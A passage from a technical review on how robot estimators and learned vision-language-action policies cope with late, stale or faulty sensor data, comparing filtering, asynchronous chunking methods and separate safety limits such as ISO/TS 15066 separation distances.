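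*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) applies this method to a target on a conveyor, a task close to the cup task. The filter corrects its estimate once, for the moment the camera captured the target, then uses the conveyor's speed to project the corrected estimate forward to the present. Kharwar's filter keeps one second of motion-sensor readings for the same purpose, because GPS positions typically arrive 50 to 200 milliseconds late.

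A late reading can also arrive after a newer one from another sensor, and is then called an out-of-sequence measurement. Cellina and colleagues restore the last estimate from before the late reading was taken, then reprocess all the measurements since that point in the order they were taken. Their car overtook others at up to 275 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 7.6 metres in a tenth of a second.

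Estimators handle late readings in different ways. When the capture time falls between two motion-sensor readings, as it often does, *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) interpolates between them. *Self-Tuning State Estimation for Adaptive Truss Structures* (2020) avoids the replay by treating the readings since capture as one equivalent measurement and making a single correction to the current estimate. *Holistic Fusion* (2025) points out that late readings are easier to handle in estimators that repeatedly fit a whole stretch of history, because these can insert the reading at its past timestamp.

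All of these methods require a known delay. Cellina and colleagues assume the delay is known, and recommend measuring an average delay in advance if no reliable figure is available. An average leaves some error when the delay varies. If the true delay is 0.1 seconds longer than the average, the robot in the aisle still misplaces the fix by 20 cm.

### Estimating an unknown delay

The review *Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2019) warns that a time offset between a camera and a motion sensor eventually makes estimates inaccurate or unstable. If engineers can't measure the offset directly, the estimator can treat it as one more unknown. *Online Temporal Calibration for Monocular Visual-Inertial Systems* (2018) estimates the offset along with the robot's motion and the positions of visible features, and reports high accuracy in simulations and experiments.

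For the robot in the aisle, the relation is

fix = true position − speed × delay.

At a steady 2 metres a second, a position fix of 12 metres could mean either that the robot is at 12 metres and the fix has no delay, or that it is at 12.5 metres and the fix is 0.25 seconds late. Every later fix at that speed fits both explanations equally well. If the fixes are late and the robot slows to 1 metre a second, their lag shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 metres, so they move forward by 0.25 metres relative to the distance the wheels measure. Dividing this shift by the change in speed gives the delay of 0.25 seconds. The shift is no larger than the typical error of a single fix, so the filter would need many fixes before and after the change in speed to measure the delay well.

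Kelly, Kyaw and Giamou (2026), in *Lost in Time?*, prove a general version of this for vehicles whose motion sensor measures acceleration and rotation instead of wheel speed. If the sensor's readings, corrected for any constant offset, stay constant, no number of delayed position, speed or orientation measurements can separate the delay from the vehicle's starting state. A longer delay with a start farther along the same path produces exactly the same data. This holds for a steady turn, and even for steady acceleration in a straight line, because the motion sensor does not measure speed. The vehicle has to vary its acceleration or turning before the delay can be estimated from the data.

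A single measurement can never separate the two, and Kelly and colleagues see this as the main problem with filters that process one measurement at a time. Simulations in *A Sliding Window Filter on the Galilean Group* (2026) support this view. A standard filter with a stored history quickly became inconsistent, meaning its errors no longer matched its reported uncertainty. An estimator that fitted measurements from a short stretch of time together did much better. Both works assume a constant delay, but the delay varies on many networks.

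Robots that spend much of their time driving at constant speed down straight aisles therefore have trouble detecting their own delays. Deliberately changing speed a few times after start-up would help, as would measuring the delay in the workshop.

### When old data should stop counting

While no readings arrive, a truthful filter should become less certain. In one dimension, each step without a reading changes the variance to

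new variance = a² × old variance + added noise,

where a is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks in one step. This is the simplest case of the formula in *To Compute or not to Compute?* (2022), on sensors that share limited computing power. For the robot in the aisle, a is 1 and the added noise is 0.01 a second. The standard deviation rises from 14 cm to 35 cm after ten seconds without a fix, and to 79 cm after a minute.

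The growth in uncertainty is only right if the errors are independent from one second to the next. A small constant error in the measured turning rate causes a sideways position error that grows with the square of the time, as Kharwar found when GPS was missing for several minutes. Growing uncertainty also weakens the innovation test. After a minute without a fix, the robot in the aisle accepts an innovation of up to 1.6 metres instead of 0.59.

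Readings eventually become too old to be worth processing. In practice, trackers set a maximum delay to limit storage and ignore anything older, according to *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023). Robot middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs, offers similar rules. ROS 2, a widely used open-source system, has two such settings, both off by default. The deadline setting specifies the longest acceptable gap between messages and triggers an alert if one is overdue. The lifespan setting makes the middleware discard a message that has waited too long for delivery.

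Neither setting measures the age of the data. The lifespan counts from publication, so an image that spent 0.3 seconds in processing beforehand starts with an age of zero. A camera driver that republishes the same frozen image 30 times a second satisfies both settings. The receiving program has to compare the capture time with the current time, and even this check fails if the driver puts a new timestamp on the old image.

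ROS 2 also makes it easy to combine readings from different times into an incoherent state. Timestamps from different sensors are rarely identical, so its approximate-time matching groups messages by how close their timestamps are. In the standard C++ version, however, the messages in a group can be any length of time apart unless the programmer sets a limit.

Coordinate transforms, such as the position of the wrist camera relative to the base of the arm, carry a similar risk. A program can request the transform for the moment an image was captured or the latest one available. A request for an exact time can fail if the data for that time has not arrived yet, and requesting the latest avoids this. But if the hand moves at 0.3 metres a second and the image is 0.1 seconds old, the latest transform puts the cup 3 cm from its true place. If the program that supplies the transforms crashes, requests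 for the latest one still succeed and return the last transform from before the crash.

### Bounds on the error

Aircraft that navigate by satellite need more than an estimate of the typical position error, so their receivers use integrity monitoring. The receiver computes a distance called the protection level. The probability that the position error exceeds this distance without a warning should be no more than a stated, very small value, such as one in ten million. The receiver warns the crew not to rely on the position if the protection level is larger than the alert limit, which is the largest error acceptable for the manoeuvre.

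If the errors of the robot in the aisle follow a bell curve, the chance of an error above 0.75 metres, or 5.33 standard deviations, is one in ten million. If the robot could tolerate an error of one metre, it could keep driving. But the constant delay puts the estimate 0.5 metres off before any noise, which raises the chance of an error above 0.75 metres to about one in 27.

Integrity monitoring therefore also allows for faults that a test might miss. One common method recomputes the position with each sensor left out in turn, and widens the bound until it covers all the results. If one sensor is faulty, at least one of these positions does not depend on it. In the warehouse, a second positioning system without the delay would disagree with the late one by half a metre, and the bound would grow by at least part of that difference. Without a second system, leaving out the late one would leave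 only the wheel measurements, whose error grows with distance. The stated probability also depends on assumptions about how often each sensor fails and how many fail together. Aviation authorities have studied satellite faults for decades, while a robot maker with a new camera and a new neural network has far less evidence for these assumptions.

### Working out which part is faulty

A robot that detects an inconsistency may still be unable to identify which component to ignore. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) examines which faults a system can identify from its consistency checks. These checks compare the outputs of different components, such as the obstacles that the camera and the lidar detect. A failed check means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong or that the check gave a false alarm.

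Suppose a car compares its camera, lidar and radar in pairs. If only the camera misses a deer, both checks that involve the camera fail and the check between lidar and radar passes. The same checks fail and pass if the lidar and radar both miss the deer and only the camera detects it. The results therefore identify the faulty sensor only under the assumption that no more than one sensor is wrong.

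Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if the results of its checks always identify every fault, provided that there are no more than κ of them. For pairwise checks that may pass when both sides are wrong, they give a set of sufficient conditions, which include

κ ≤ (number of possible faults − 1) / 2

and a requirement that each possible fault be covered by at least κ checks. With three sensors and one possible fault each, κ can be at most 1.

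They then apply the theory to Apollo, the open-source self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They monitored four components, the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the program that fuses their results, with 18 checks for missing or false obstacles, wrong positions and wrong classes. How many faults the system can identify depends heavily on how reliable the checks are:

| Behaviour of the checks | Faults the system can always identify |
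|---|---|
| A check fails whenever anything it covers is faulty | up to 5 |
| A check may pass if everything it covers is faulty | up to 3 |
| A check may pass whenever something it covers is faulty | 0 |

Antonante and colleagues describe the last kind as the easiest to build in practice. The guarantee therefore does not hold for the checks engineers are most likely to have, although a monitor may still be right most of the time.

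In simulated driving, the best overall method, which weighs the results by probability, correctly judged 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. That figure overstates the method's performance if most faults are absent most of the time. The method caught 67% of the faults that occurred, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. It was less accurate at detecting whether any fault was present (77%) than a rule that raises an alarm whenever any check fails (89%), because it sometimes explained a failed check as a false alarm.

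One simulated scenario shows the value and limits of such checks. A car approached a deer that the radar detected but the camera missed. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and neither the camera nor the lidar detected it. Because the remaining checks passed, the alarm cleared and stayed off until the deer came back into the radar's view, so a car that waited to confirm the alarm might have kept driving.

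These checks can also miss a constant delay. The position check allows differences of up to 2.5 metres. At the car's speed of 8.43 metres a second, an unrecognised camera delay of 0.25 seconds would make the deer appear about 2.1 metres too far away, and the check would pass.

### Where the error models come from

These methods depend on knowing how the sensors err. The Kalman filter needs the size of the noise, the replay of late readings needs the delay, and integrity monitoring needs the probability of each fault. Antonante and colleagues assume that designers know the possible failures in advance. They suggest adding an "unknown failure" to the list, but this helps only if some check reacts to such a failure.

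Kharwar's tests show how a wrong noise figure can harm a position estimate. He compared his filter with robot_localization, the most widely used program of its kind, on twelve recordings of a Segway-based robot on a university campus, each about an hour or longer. The GPS data listed a standard deviation of 3 metres, but on one day 5% of the positions were more than 46.6 metres off. According to Kharwar, robot_localization used the listed figure, rejected many usable positions as outliers, and relied on wheel measurements instead. Its typical error that day was 265.5 metres, compared with 49.7 metres for his own filter, which adjusts the noise figure to recent innovations.

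Kharwar was testing his own software, and the stated noise does not explain every result. On two other days the GPS errors were nearly the same, yet robot_localization was off by 11.5 metres on one and 55.7 metres on the other. Still, his filter had the smaller error in ten of the twelve recordings.

One of its two losses came from the opposite mistake. After 211 seconds without GPS, the filter had loosened its test to let the signal back in. The receiver then delivered 105 false positions, all 720 to 840 metres from the true position. They all passed the loosened test and together pulled the estimate nearly 800 metres away. The filter took up to three minutes to recover. The stricter program rejected the false positions and had a typical error of 10.6 metres over the whole recording, compared with 98.3 metres for Kharwar's filter.

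Kharwar proposes also rejecting any position that implies an impossible speed, such as more than 20 metres a second, and says that these positions implied about 3,400 metres a second. But 720 metres in 211 seconds is 3.4 metres a second, so the first false position would pass this check. A limit closer to the robot's real speed of about 1.5 metres a second would have caught it.

Assumptions about independence matter as much as the size of the noise. In *Robust Belief Roadmap*, Bopardikar, Englot and Speranzon (2013) plan routes for robots whose sensors sometimes return nothing, as when a lidar points at a window. They give each place a probability of a missed reading and assume that misses are independent over time and between sensors. If a sensor independently misses one reading in five, ten misses in a row should happen about once in ten million tries. But a long glass wall could cause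 ten in a row every time the robot passes. The planner can allow for the wall if somebody has marked it on the map, but Bopardikar and colleagues admit that the probability of a missed reading is generally hard to know precisely.

The approach also needs an explicit estimate to check. A neural network that turns images directly into actions produces neither a predicted reading nor S, so engineers have to run a separate estimator beside it or build detectors for other signs of error.

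## Training policies to act on old and unreliable observations

Many researchers in robot learning would rather train the policy network to cope with late and faulty input than run a separate estimator, partly because some delay always remains. In *DEFLECT*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how long the VLA model π0.5 takes to compute a chunk of actions. It took 57.1 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a fast consumer graphics card, and 152.0 milliseconds on the cheaper RTX 5070. At 50 control steps a second, two to seven full steps pass in that time.

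Advocates of training policies on old and unreliable observations argue that a policy can learn which errors matter. An estimator is designed to keep the position error small everywhere, but a 3 cm error that would make an arm miss a cup during a grasp is tolerable when the arm is carrying the cup through open air. A policy trained on the whole task can learn to move quickly in the open and slow down to grasp the cup.

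Examples of delay also cost almost nothing. A recorded demonstration contains the image and the action from every moment, so pairing an image with the action from five steps later gives a training example for a camera that is five steps late. This needs no extra time on the robot and no model of the sensor's noise. (Zoox has trained its object detector on stale sensor data, and other groups train policies with blacked-out cameras.)

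### What a robot has to remember when its data is late

Theorists describe many control tasks as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A policy that receives the current state therefore needs no memory. When observations are delayed, the policy does need memory, because the newest observation describes an earlier state.

Suppose each image reaches a robot arm's policy five control steps late, which is 0.1 seconds at 50 steps a second. The newest image shows the hand 10 cm along its path. The hand is now at 12 cm if the policy has commanded 0.2 metres a second since the camera took that image, but still at 10 cm if it has commanded no movement. The image is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the image cannot choose the right command in both.

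The robot can resolve this by remembering what it has commanded. For a fixed delay of d steps, its extended state at step t is

(observation from step t − d, the d actions from step t − d to step t − 1).

At the next step, a newer observation arrives, and the robot drops the oldest action from the list and adds the one it has just chosen. The newer observation depends only on the previous observation, the dropped action, and chance. The extended state therefore holds everything relevant that the robot can know, so the usual methods for Markov decision processes work again. This assumes that each observation, though late, describes the full state at the time it was made.

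The number of extended states grows quickly with the delay. With ten possible commands and a delay of five steps, each observation splits into 100,000 extended states. That is too many for a method that stores a separate entry for each one, but a neural network needs only a few more inputs. Five commands of seven numbers each add 35 inputs.

Even the best policy for the extended state usually performs worse than one with current data, because it has to choose the action that is best on average over everything that might have happened during the delay. If a person is equally likely to have pushed the cup 5 cm left or 5 cm right, a hand aimed at the middle misses it either way. When the delay varies, the policy also needs the age of each observation, and its list of actions must cover the longest delay.

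### A walking robot that learns when to ignore its map

Policies can also learn how much to trust a sensor. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a well-known example, a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. ANYmal builds a height map of the ground from its cameras or laser scanners, so it can lift its feet before it reaches a step. But the map is often wrong, because snow and tall grass look like solid ground and errors in the robot's estimated position shift the whole map.

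Miki and colleagues trained a "teacher" policy in simulation, giving it the true shape of the ground and other quantities that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as friction. They then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher's actions using only body and joint measurements and a deliberately corrupted height map. The corruption ranged from slight noise to errors that made the map useless. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from these inputs.

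The part of the student that combines the two sources is called a belief encoder. It carries a summary of recent measurements from one step to the next and computes

belief = part based on the summary + gate × features of the current height map.

The gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the summary. If a foot sinks through what the map shows as solid ground, the leg measurements contradict the map. The gate can then move towards zero, so that the robot relies on its leg measurements instead of the map. With this controller, ANYmal finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers.

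The gate plays a role similar to the gain in a Kalman filter, but the network learns it from examples instead of computing it from noise values an engineer specifies. An engineer still has to choose which corruptions to simulate. The robot also can't use its legs to detect errors in the map until they touch the ground. If the map shows level ground where there is a hole, the robot detects the hole only when a foot drops into it.

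### Moving while the policy computes

The inference delay of a VLA model, counted in control steps, is

computing time / length of a control step, rounded down.

At 50 steps a second, 100 milliseconds of computing delays the robot's response by five steps. When the delay isn't a whole number of steps, some researchers round down and others round up. On a robot that runs at 30 steps a second, 57.1 milliseconds of computing on an RTX 5090 is about 1.7 steps, so it can count as one step or two.

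Under asynchronous inference, a robot carries out one action chunk while it computes the next, so it doesn't have to keep stopping to wait. Suppose the camera captures an image at step 100 and the delay is five steps. The arm uses actions left over from the old chunk during steps 100 to 104, and the new chunk arrives at step 105. The new chunk's first five actions were meant for steps that have already passed, so the arm discards them and starts with the sixth.

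*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) identifies three problems with this simple scheme. The new chunk may not continue the movement of the old one, it relies on an old observation, and the arm can't react to anything new until the next chunk arrives. As an example of the first problem, the old chunk might steer the hand around the left side of a bottle, while the new one steers it around the right. Either path is safe, but switching between them could drive the hand into the bottle.

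**Real-time chunking** makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that generate actions by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a chunk over several refinement steps. At each step, the network outputs the direction in which to change the numbers. While the policy computes, the robot is already committed to its next five actions. The algorithm compares these with the first five actions of the unfinished chunk and adjusts the direction to bring the two closer together. The rest of the chunk has to fit those five actions, much as software fills a gap in a photograph to match its surroundings.

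This method needs no retraining, but it triples the computation in the refinement steps. On an older RTX 3090 card, Agouzoul measured 469.7 milliseconds per chunk with the method and 405.2 without it. The extra 64.5 milliseconds add about three control steps, at 50 steps a second, to the delay the method is meant to compensate for.

A policy can also learn real-time chunking during training. For each example, the algorithm draws a random delay, gives the network the correct actions for that many steps, and trains it to produce only the remaining ones. When the robot runs, the network receives the committed actions as input and computes the rest with no measurable overhead. Its input is an old observation and the actions since then, which is the extended state from the theory of delayed decisions.

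**VLASH** uses the committed actions to work out where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. If each action is a displacement,

predicted robot state = current robot state + sum of the committed displacements.

If a robot's hand is at 10 cm and is committed to five more displacements of 4 mm each, VLASH predicts that it will reach 12 cm. The policy receives this predicted position together with the old image. In training, VLASH pairs an image with the robot's state and actions from a few steps later, so the network learns to rely on the state for the robot's current position. The prediction is only approximate if the commands are speeds or torques instead of displacements.

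**A2C2** leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small second network that runs at every control step. This network takes the newest observation, the planned action and the action's place in the chunk, and outputs a correction to that action. A2C2 therefore gives the robot newer data, unlike the other three methods, which help it act on old data. The network took 7.27 milliseconds on the RTX 3090, well within a 20-millisecond control step.

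### How the four methods compare

The original tests of these methods used different software, tasks and policies. Agouzoul, whose paper grew out of a bachelor's thesis, put all four methods into the same software and compared them in two simulators.

Earlier tests had mostly stopped at a delay of four steps. To find realistic delays, Agouzoul took another group's latency estimates for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and converted them to control steps at 50 steps a second.

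| Where the policy runs | Estimated latency | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre card (B100), no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Consumer card (RTX 4090), no network | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Computer on the robot (Jetson Thor) | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server (B100) over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Nearby server (B100) over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Nearby server (B100) over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Cloud server (B100), fast wired link | 23.4 ms | 1 |
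| Cloud server (B100), slow link over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

The estimates assume that the software uses the hardware efficiently, and actual delays can be much longer. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, Zhu and colleagues measured 78.8 milliseconds. *RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 272.9 milliseconds for the same model and card, using the standard PyTorch software. At 50 steps a second, the estimated delay is one step, and the measured delays are 3 and 13 steps.

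The first simulator, Kinetix, has fast two-dimensional tasks such as throwing and catching. Agouzoul used ten of them, with a small policy that received positions and speeds as numbers instead of images, and ran each method 2,048 times per task and setting. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, A2C2 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, while simple asynchronous execution succeeded in fewer than 40%. Training-time chunking did better than inference-time chunking at delays of two steps or more. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, inference-time chunking was barely better than simple asynchronous execution.

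In the other simulator, LIBERO, an arm uses camera images to handle household objects. Agouzoul tested the VLA model SmolVLA on 40 tasks with ten attempts each. The table gives approximate success rates.

| Method | No delay | 20 steps' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple asynchronous execution | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking at inference | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, trained on delays up to 4 | 57% | 33% |
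| Real-time chunking, trained on delays up to 8 | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained on delays up to 4 | 57–61% | 49% |
| VLASH, trained on delays up to 16 | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A delay of 20 steps is realistic, since it matches the 405 milliseconds that SmolVLA needed on the RTX 3090. With 400 attempts per setting, two methods with success rates near 60% can differ by about seven points by chance. A2C2's lead of roughly ten points at delays of 4, 8 and 15 steps is larger than that, but its smaller lead over VLASH at 20 steps could be due to chance.

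The column without delay also involves old data. The standard setting executed all 50 actions in a chunk, so the last action relied on an image 49 steps old. This may explain why A2C2, which uses a new observation at every step, did better than simple execution even without delay. Inference-time chunking may have had a different advantage, since its settings allowed a new chunk after as few as ten actions.

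The methods also differed in how much the choice of training delays affected them. On Kinetix, training-time chunking performed about the same whether it was trained on delays of up to 4, 8 or 15 steps, and its performance declined only gradually beyond the training range. With VLASH, training on delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4 helped when the real delay was at least six steps, but lowered performance by nearly ten percentage points at short delays. An engineer who uses VLASH therefore needs a good estimate of the delay before training.

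On LIBERO, training-time chunking lost about half or more of its success rate at a delay of 20 steps. A delay of eight steps commits 8 of 50 actions on LIBERO, compared with 8 of 30 or 8 of 16 on Kinetix. At the same delay, LIBERO's longer chunks therefore contain a smaller share of committed actions, not a larger one as Agouzoul suggests. The cause of the loss is still unclear, but it could be the camera images, the larger model or the longer time between chunks.

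Agouzoul treats VLASH's steady results on LIBERO as an upper limit because, following the original VLASH code, he gave the policy the arm's true future state, which a real robot would not have. The software could not predict that state by simply adding the commands to the current state, since the commands are speeds and the state consists of positions. On Kinetix, a version with true future states performed about as well as the normal one. An arm moving freely may be just as predictable, but one whose gripper is pushing against a drawer can end up somewhere other than its commands imply.

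All of these tests used a constant delay and a simulated robot. Real delays vary with the load on the processor and the network, which would probably be harder for VLASH to handle because it requires a known delay range.

### What commands cannot predict

Most objects in LIBERO stay still until the arm touches them, so the main change during a delay is the arm's own motion, which the robot can largely predict from its commands. In one LIBERO test by Zhu and colleagues, π0.5 trained with VLASH succeeded in an average of 95.5% of attempts over delays of one to four steps. *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, reports results that average 79.6% for π0.5 with simple asynchronous execution over the same delays. The two versions of the model were trained differently, so VLASH may not account for the whole difference.

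The robot's commands contain much less information about a moving cup than about the robot's own motion. If a conveyor belt carried the cup at 0.25 metres a second in every demonstration, the policy can learn to reach 2.5 cm ahead to make up for a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the belt now runs at 0.35 metres a second, the hand misses the cup by 1 cm. The policy could estimate the new speed from several successive images, but usually not from one. If somebody picks up the cup after the camera has captured the last image, the policy cannot detect this from that image.

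DEFLECT trains a policy to anticipate motion that follows a pattern. During training, the recording contains the later images that the robot will lack when it acts. The method takes two moments from a demonstration, one to four steps apart, and has a fixed copy of the policy compute a chunk from each. The trainable policy then receives only its normal, outdated input, and training makes it favour the chunk computed from the later moment. The loss for this preference is

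−log σ(β × (change in error on the earlier chunk − change in error on the later chunk)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each change compares the trainable policy's error with that of the fixed copy, and β sets the strength of the preference. Zhu and colleagues set β to 1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the error on the later chunk then falls by 1 and the error on the earlier chunk rises by 1, the loss falls to 0.13. A second term keeps the policy close to the demonstrated actions. This term is essential, because without it the average success rate on Kinetix dropped from 89.2% to 15.1%.

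On Kinetix with a delay of four steps, DEFLECT reached 86.1%, compared with 81.9% for VLASH. The gain was much larger on LIBERO with GR00T N1.7, a VLA model from Nvidia. At the same delay, simple asynchronous execution succeeded in 50.4% of attempts and DEFLECT in 73.1%. But continuing ordinary training raised success to 62.3%, so about half of this gain came from the extra training alone. Directly training the policy to copy the later chunk gave 65.8%. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the preferences, success fell to 36.5%, so learning to favour the later chunk clearly matters.

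DEFLECT added only 0.74 points on average when π0.5 had already been trained with VLASH. One plausible reason is that VLASH already accounts for the arm's own motion, and little else changes in LIBERO during a delay.

Zhu and colleagues also tested DEFLECT on a real two-armed robot that had to put a cube into a cup on a moving conveyor and then retrieve the cup. The robot succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts with DEFLECT, 25 with VLASH and 14 with simple asynchronous execution. The difference between DEFLECT and VLASH could easily be due to chance. In another test, the robot had to hit targets that appeared briefly at random positions. It hit 13.6 targets in 30 seconds with DEFLECT and 10.4 with VLASH. DEFLECT can't predict where a random target will appear, so the gain probably came from better movement once the target was visible.

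### Using newer observations before the chunk ends

PACT-VLA generates four or eight candidate chunks from one camera image, then uses a newer image to choose between them. The camera keeps capturing images while the policy computes. One control step before the arm switches to a new chunk, the software checks how well each candidate fits the latest image.

To do this, it mixes random noise into each candidate and runs the policy with the newer image. The policy outputs the direction in which it would change the noisy actions. If this direction leads back towards the candidate, the candidate is close to what the policy would have generated from the newer image. The arm carries out the candidate with the smallest mismatch between the policy's direction and the direction back to the candidate. On an RTX 5090, computing the candidates and choosing one took 60.2 milliseconds. At 30 control steps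 a second, this fits within the two steps that computing a single chunk already took.

On Kinetix with a delay of four steps, PACT-VLA succeeded in 77.2% of attempts, compared with 62.2% for inference-time chunking. When Zhu and colleagues scored the candidates with the original image instead of the newer one, success was 62.0%, so the newer image accounts for almost all of the gain. On LIBERO with GR00T N1.7, success rose from 51.2% to 56.4%. At a delay of one step, the method slightly reduced success on LIBERO because no newer image is available.

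On a real robot, PACT-VLA raised average success from 60% to 82% across three tasks, with 50 attempts at each: toasting bread, loading a dishwasher and pouring coffee beans. Using the original image to choose among the candidates gave only 64.7%. But the candidates still come from the old image. If the cup has moved 10 cm since that image was taken, PACT-VLA can pick the candidate that comes closest, but they may all miss the cup.

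Another option is to run the slow and fast parts of a policy separately. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, a large vision-language model interprets an image and the instruction at a low rate and stores the result in memory. A smaller network combines this memory with current camera images and joint readings to choose actions. In training, the memory is usually 1 to 40 steps old, and the smaller network receives the memory's age as an input. The table gives the success rate on LIBERO for different ranges of memory age in training and different memory update rates.

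| Age of the memory in training | Always current | 5 updates a second | 2.5 a second | 1 a second | 1 every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 to 8 steps | 79.5% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 to 40 steps | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 1 to 80 steps | 81.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

The network in the top row also received current images, but it failed almost every time when its memory was up to two seconds old, because it had never been trained with old memories. Training with memories up to eight steps old helped little at the slowest update rates. LIBERO normally runs at 20 control steps a second, so a memory that the model updates once a second can be 20 steps old or more.

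In a further test, the object shifted 5 cm sideways when the gripper came within 10 cm of it. The two-part policy succeeded in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for a conventional VLA model of similar size that the researchers trained themselves. The two-part policy succeeded in 89.4% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks, so a sudden change remained difficult even with current images.

RAVEL, a system by Chen and colleagues, combines current images with faster action generation. It keeps a queue of future actions at different stages of refinement, with the next action always one refinement step from completion. At each control step, it refines every action once, carries out the first, and adds a new random action at the end. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, this cut the time from an observation to the first action based on it from 272.9 to 93.5 milliseconds.

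On a real arm, the median age of the image used to choose an action was 118 milliseconds with RAVEL and 244 with VLASH. RAVEL returned 15 of 20 table-tennis balls, while VLASH returned 5. They did almost equally well at grasping a cube on a conveyor, with 19 and 18 successes out of 20. This is probably because a policy can learn to reach ahead when a conveyor moves predictably, whereas table-tennis balls arrive on different paths and leave little time for a correction. A ball moving at 4 metres a second travels about half a metre in 126 milliseconds, the difference between the two median ages.

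A robot can also run its policy early when something unexpected happens. In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that computing new action chunks frequently lets a robot react quickly but can make its movement inconsistent. Their system normally uses most of a chunk before computing another. Meanwhile, up to 15 times a second, a small network compares the current image with the one used to compute the current chunk and estimates how much the right actions have changed. If the estimate exceeds a threshold twice in a row, the policy runs again immediately.

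Wu and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of the estimates from undisturbed demonstrations fall below it. They then tested a real arm while a person repeatedly put a hand in its path or moved the plate it had to place an object on. They report an average success rate of 95% across undisturbed and disturbed conditions, 55 percentage points above the best alternative. The comparison depends on having suitable examples, since they trained the small network on 160 recorded demonstrations with disturbances for each task.

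### When the age is wrong

A policy that has learned to use the age of its data depends on that age being accurate. RAVEL normally measures age from when the camera captures an image, so the age includes the time the vision-language model takes to process it. In a simulation with moving objects, Chen and colleagues instead reset the age to zero when processing finished. The success rate fell from 44.9% to 16.7%, even though the trained network and the timing of the computation were unchanged.

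However, a policy that knows an image's correct age still lacks information about what happened after the image was captured. In the same simulator, Chen and colleagues increased the delay of the vision-language model's images from two steps to eight. Success fell from 46.9% to 31.1%, even though the action network received the correct age each time.

A frozen camera makes the recorded age of its images wrong, and none of these training schemes is designed for that error. If the driver puts a new timestamp on the old image, A2C2 corrects each action as though the image were current, and PACT-VLA chooses its chunk using the same old view. Wu and colleagues' event detector would compare two identical images and would not trigger the policy early. With their settings of 50 actions per chunk and a delay of five steps, the arm would carry out 45 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, before the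 policy ran again on the same image.

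## Limiting movement whatever the robot believes

An old image with a new timestamp gets past both kinds of protection described so far. Functional safety engineers, who work to keep machines safe when parts fail, assume that estimates and policies will sometimes be wrong in ways nobody foresaw. They want a simpler, separate function to limit the harm when that happens.

Supporters' best argument for these limits is that they are easier to prove safe. Machine safety standards grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously, and the highest grade, performance level e (PL e), allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. To show by testing alone that a learned controller meets this standard, a company would need about thirty million hours without a failure, or a hundred robots running day and night for 34 years. It would arguably have to start again whenever it retrained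 the network. A function that only compares a speed with a limit is small enough for an engineer to analyse instead. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that, because learned controllers often come without formal guarantees, a separate mechanism should keep the system within provably safe states even when the main controller would not.

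Such a limit also works when the cause of the fault is unknown. A speed limit of 0.25 metres a second restrains an arm in the same way whether the bad command came from a frozen camera, a wrong clock or a poorly trained network. An estimator, by contrast, has to detect the fault, and training has to have included something like it.

### The distance a robot needs to stop

For robots that work near people, the best-known limit is the protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to slow down or stop. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) gives the formula, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

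Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr.

The table applies it to a person walking at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that approaches at 1.0 metres a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The last column adds 0.2 seconds of data age to the reaction time.

| Term | Current data | Data 0.2 s old |
|---|---|---|
| Sh: the person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
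| Sr: the robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Ss: the robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C: intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Zd: uncertainty in the person's position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Zr: uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Sp: required distance | 1.15 m | 1.67 m |

The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand or arm can reach past the edge of the monitored zone before the sensor detects it. The last three values are only examples, but they do not affect the increase, which is

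(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres.

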